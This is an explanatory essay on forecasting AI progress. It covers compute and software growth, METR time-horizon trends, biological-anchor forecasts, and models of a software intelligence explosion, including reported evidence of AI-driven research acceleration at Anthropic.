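Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year, with a factor of 1.4 coming from better chips and the rest from higher spending, and software improves threefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. If spending stops growing, effective compute grows only 1.4 × 3 = 4.2-fold a year. Growth slows further if software gains depend on scale, because some of those gains will stop when training runs stop getting much larger.

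| Growth in training compute per year | Software progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Time to a 1,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 times | 15 times | 2.6 years |
| 1.4 times | 3 times (unaffected by the slowdown) | 4.2 times | 4.8 years |
| 1.4 times | 1.9 times (half of it depends on compute growth) | 2.7 times | 6.9 years |
| 1.4 times | 1.3 times (all of it depends on compute growth) | 1.8 times | 12 years |

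The last two rows assume that the dependent part of software progress slows in proportion to compute growth. Growth of 1.4 times a year produces 21% as many doublings as growth of 5 times a year. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, so two forecasters who agree about the past can differ by a factor of two or three on how long the next 1,000-fold increase will take.

Spending can't keep growing at this pace for long. If the cost of a training run has to rise 3.6-fold a year, from $1 billion today, it will reach about $580 billion in five years. Local opposition may slow this growth sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a count of at least 20 American data center projects canceled because of it in the first three months of 2026.

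How much a slowdown matters also depends on the measure of performance. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a leading developer with one whose budget never grows, which gives the same two rates of 15 and 4.2 times a year. Suppose both developers' models now get 20% of the questions on a benchmark wrong, and errors fall with an exponent of 0.154, as the reducible loss did for DeepMind's Chinchilla models. After ten years the leader would score 99.7% and the other developer 97.8%. These scores are close, but the leader's model would make only a seventh as many mistakes, so on tasks where any mistake means failure, it could get about seven times as far before failing. Fogelson and colleagues prove that such gaps always close eventually on measures with a maximum, such as percentage scores, but can last or widen forever on measures without one, such as the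 length of task a model can finish.

### Forecasting the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, created the best-known measure of this second type. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, first timed skilled people on a collection of tasks. For each model they then fitted a curve to its successes and failures, which has roughly this form:

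$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{b}}$$

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, p is the model's chance of completing it, and b is how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. H is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though models usually finish much faster.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found a nearly identical doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, but only 131 days for models released since 2023. The horizon therefore grew by a factor of about 6.9 a year in the later period, compared with 3.6 a year over the whole period.

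The newest models have become too capable for METR's test to measure their time horizons reliably. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If the 131-day doubling trend continues, the horizon would reach one working month (about 167 hours) in August 2026 starting from the upper end of that interval, but not until the end of 2027 starting from the lower end. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes capabilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder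 to measure.

A straight trend line also assumes that each doubling of task length is about equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without that assumption and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons as models passed through that range may have come from measuring progress by task length.

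METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI to argue that extrapolations of the METR trend greatly overestimate what models can do on real research tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. These data cover only four months at one company, but METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The trend is better evidence of how fast models are improving than of when they will be able to do a particular job.

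In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker modeled how slower growth in compute would affect this trend. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithmic progress comes from spending compute on research. Since compute and the horizon had both grown at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they concluded that the horizon's growth rate must be proportional to that of compute. If compute growth fell from 3.5 times a year to 1.4 times, the horizon's doubling time would rise from 7 months to 26. Using OpenAI's own projections of its compute, they estimated that models would reach one-month tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

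That large delay depends on an assumption that is hard to check, because the two quantities have always grown together and no one has seen what happens when only one slows. Growth since 2023 doesn't fit strict proportionality very well. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that the horizon began growing faster without a matching increase in the growth of compute costs, because developers had found a new source of progress, training by reward, that at first needed little compute. The post expected the slower trend to return in 2026 or 2027, once that training took up a sizable share of compute. The model of Whitfill and colleagues also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which would weaken the link further.

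### Forecasts anchored to the brain

Another approach is to estimate how much compute it would take to match what the brain can do. The most detailed version is the 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. She then lowered that amount for each later year to account for better algorithms, and projected chip prices and budgets to estimate when somebody could afford the training.

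The lowest of Cotra's six anchors was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up and reaches about the age of 30:

$$10^{15}\ \text{FLOP per second} \times 10^{9}\ \text{seconds} = 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The highest anchor was the computation performed by every animal nervous system since neurons evolved, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Repeating evolution's search without shortcuts would take that much computation. Cotra gave the highest and lowest anchors little weight and relied mostly on those in between, which combined the size of the brain with scaling laws for neural networks. The result was a median date of around 2050.

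Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the compute a task needs depends on the algorithm, and that nobody knows the algorithm for general intelligence or has reason to think it uses compute the way a brain does. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts. He also noted that Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict human-level AI for about 2010, and that forecasters had long tended to put it about 30 years away, as Cotra did.

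Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were more useful for setting rough bounds than for picking a year. He argued that if the compute needed to repeat evolution will become affordable this century, human-level AI this century is likely, because researchers will probably find a method that needs less compute. This is a fair defense of the upper anchor, though researchers with enough compute to match evolution would still need to know what environment to run it in.

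Meta has already trained a model, Llama 3.1, with nearly 40 times as much compute as the lower anchor, the lifetime anchor, and in most respects the result was nothing like an adult human. This supports Yudkowsky's point that an amount of compute means little without a method. But Cotra had expected the lifetime anchor to be too low and gave it a weight of only about 5%.

How much the 17 orders of magnitude between the anchors matter depends on how fast effective compute grows. At 15-fold growth a year, it would cover the whole range in about 14 years. At 4.2-fold it would take 27 years, and at the rate of chip progress alone, 116 years. Growth rates therefore matter at least as much to the forecast as the comparison with the brain. Cotra's report was too cautious about algorithmic progress. It assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, or 26 to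 41% progress a year, while most estimates for language models are at least 2.7 times a year. In 2022, Cotra moved the median to an earlier date, about 2040, partly because AI that could automate its own research now seemed transformative enough to count.

### A cheaper method that nobody has found

In *Foom & Doom* (2025), Steven Byrnes treats the brain as proof that a much better method exists, rather than as a basis for estimating how much computation current methods will need. His reason is that people learn so much from so little experience. If researchers found that method, they would already have far more than enough hardware. The chips that trained Llama 3.1 performed 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a human upbringing's worth of computation, about every two days. (Across the full range of estimates for the brain, matching an upbringing would take them between half an hour and seven months.) Byrnes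 therefore expects that AI of this kind could go from unimpressive to beyond human ability with little further research, and that trends in language models could not be used to predict this.

The long-missed solution to 3SUM and the sudden jumps in many textbook algorithms support the view that AI algorithms could also improve suddenly. AI trend lines are smooth partly because they average over many techniques, so their smoothness is weak evidence against a rare jump.

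The history of neural networks gives less support for a sudden jump. Even the Transformer brought most of its gains gradually, as developers scaled it up over several years. New methods also usually start out worse than old ones that thousands of people have tuned. Competitors would probably notice a promising early version and spend heavily on it, which would spread the jump over several years. Knowing that a method exists is also no help in predicting when anybody will find it. Some of the brain's advantage may come from evolution, and a new learning rule wouldn't supply that part. A sudden jump is possible, but human sample efficiency is much better evidence that large improvements remain than that they will come all at once.

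### When AI does the research

AI could also find such methods itself. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI research on AI, with the stock of chips held fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further, but ideas also get harder to find. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If AI does all the research, each doubling takes

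$$2^{\,1-r}$$

times as long as the one before. With r = 0.7 each doubling takes 23% longer than the last, and progress fades. With r = 2 each takes half as long.

Tadepalli argues that a single number of this kind obscures two separate requirements: efficiency, which is how much research AI can do per unit of compute on tasks it can already handle, and capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. If every task is necessary and people have to do 10% of them, even unlimited AI work on the other 90% could speed up research at most tenfold. Tadepalli assumes instead that more work on some tasks can partly make up for less on others, which raises the limit to about 370 times. Capability alone isn't enough either. If a fixed number of chips can run only 1,000 AI researchers, letting them take on more kinds of task spreads the same 1,000 more thinly.

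An explosion therefore requires both returns to exceed one. Tadepalli estimates them from growth rates, each given as a yearly change in the natural logarithm:

$$r_{\text{efficiency}} = \frac{0.92}{0.86} \approx 1.07, \qquad r_{\text{capability}} = \frac{1.31 \times 0.46 \times 1.93}{(1 - 0.61) \times 0.86} \approx 3.45$$

The 0.92 means that AI gets about 2.5 times as efficient a year, and the 0.86 that research staff grow about 2.4-fold. In the second formula, 1.93 is the growth of METR's time horizon since 2023, and 0.46 is the share of it that Whitfill and colleagues attribute to software. The 1.31 converts longer horizons into automated work, so that each doubling automates about 60% of what people still have to do. The 0.61 measures how well tasks can replace one another. (The published 3.45 uses unrounded inputs.)

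Both estimates are above one, but the one for efficiency is only 1.07. By the formula above, that would make each doubling 5% faster than the last, so this explosion would start very slowly. Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, and efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect scattered historical data.

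Efficiency is also the largest source of uncertainty. Knowing its true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Anson Ho's guess that training efficiency improves tenfold a year would give returns of about 2.7. One of the four estimates that Tadepalli combines counts only innovations that help equally at every scale, and using it alone would give returns of about 0.1.

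The capability estimate may be too high. The figure of 1.31 comes from the lengths of 96 tasks that METR chose for testing, while real research includes projects that last months. But even 0.52, the bottom of Tadepalli's range for that figure, would put capability returns at about 1.4, so efficiency still looks like the more likely obstacle.

### Compute for experiments

Tadepalli's model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute they need for experiments, which could be a serious omission. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. Most of the rest went to experiments and other training that never reached a product.

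Whether this limits progress depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Suppose the two matter equally at the start, and AI multiplies the amount of thinking by 100 while compute for experiments stays the same. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is 2, research output rises about 30-fold. If it is 0.5, output less than doubles, no matter how many AI researchers a company adds.

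In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, using data on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted all research compute alike, the elasticity was well above 1, which implies that thinking could replace experiments. When they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, it was close to zero, which implies that thinking could hardly replace them. The data aren't sufficient to tell which estimate is right. Researchers learn a lot from small experiments, but the largest known gains in training efficiency barely show up in them, which is a reason to take the second result seriously.

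A METR test gives some idea of how far AI agents get by themselves. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors spend about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% gain. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000, starting from a version that people had already improved 78 times. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%. The agents found cheap improvements quickly, then mostly stopped finding more. Stronger models have come out since, so the result is better evidence of how improvements on this task get harder to find than of what current agents can do.

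Scale dependence could also cut an explosion short. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example, where capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, AI researchers could keep inventing methods, but no training run would be large enough to benefit from them, and capability would stop at T². A good counterargument, also in the appendix, is that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. With a fixed stock of chips, human or AI researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs. Academic groups already do this, though nobody has shown that such methods would improve as fast.

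### Signs of feedback so far

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also estimates how strong the feedback must be for progress to sustain itself. Each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that gain is about 9% a point, well below the threshold even if their reports are accurate. But the effect per point has probably been rising.

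METR published more direct evidence in November 2026 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

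These findings are evidence against the slowdown that some forecasters expected for 2026, at least at one company and on one index. But outsiders can't check them well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to avoid helping competitors. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive.

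Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Taken literally, this doubling would pass the 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than five points higher. But METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, and the company as a whole sped up only about twofold. Either the staff overestimated their gains or something other than staff time, such as compute for experiments, was limiting progress. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the assessment.

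A speed-up of 1.9 is also not yet an explosion. Anthropic's compute was still growing, and one acceleration doesn't show that the next will be as large. The index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes it as plausible that AI will speed up in programming and mathematics well before it does in messier work. The paper also outlines how this narrow progress could spread. A system that only optimizes benchmarks might find a much more sample-efficient way to learn, one that lets a model keep updating its parameters while people use it.
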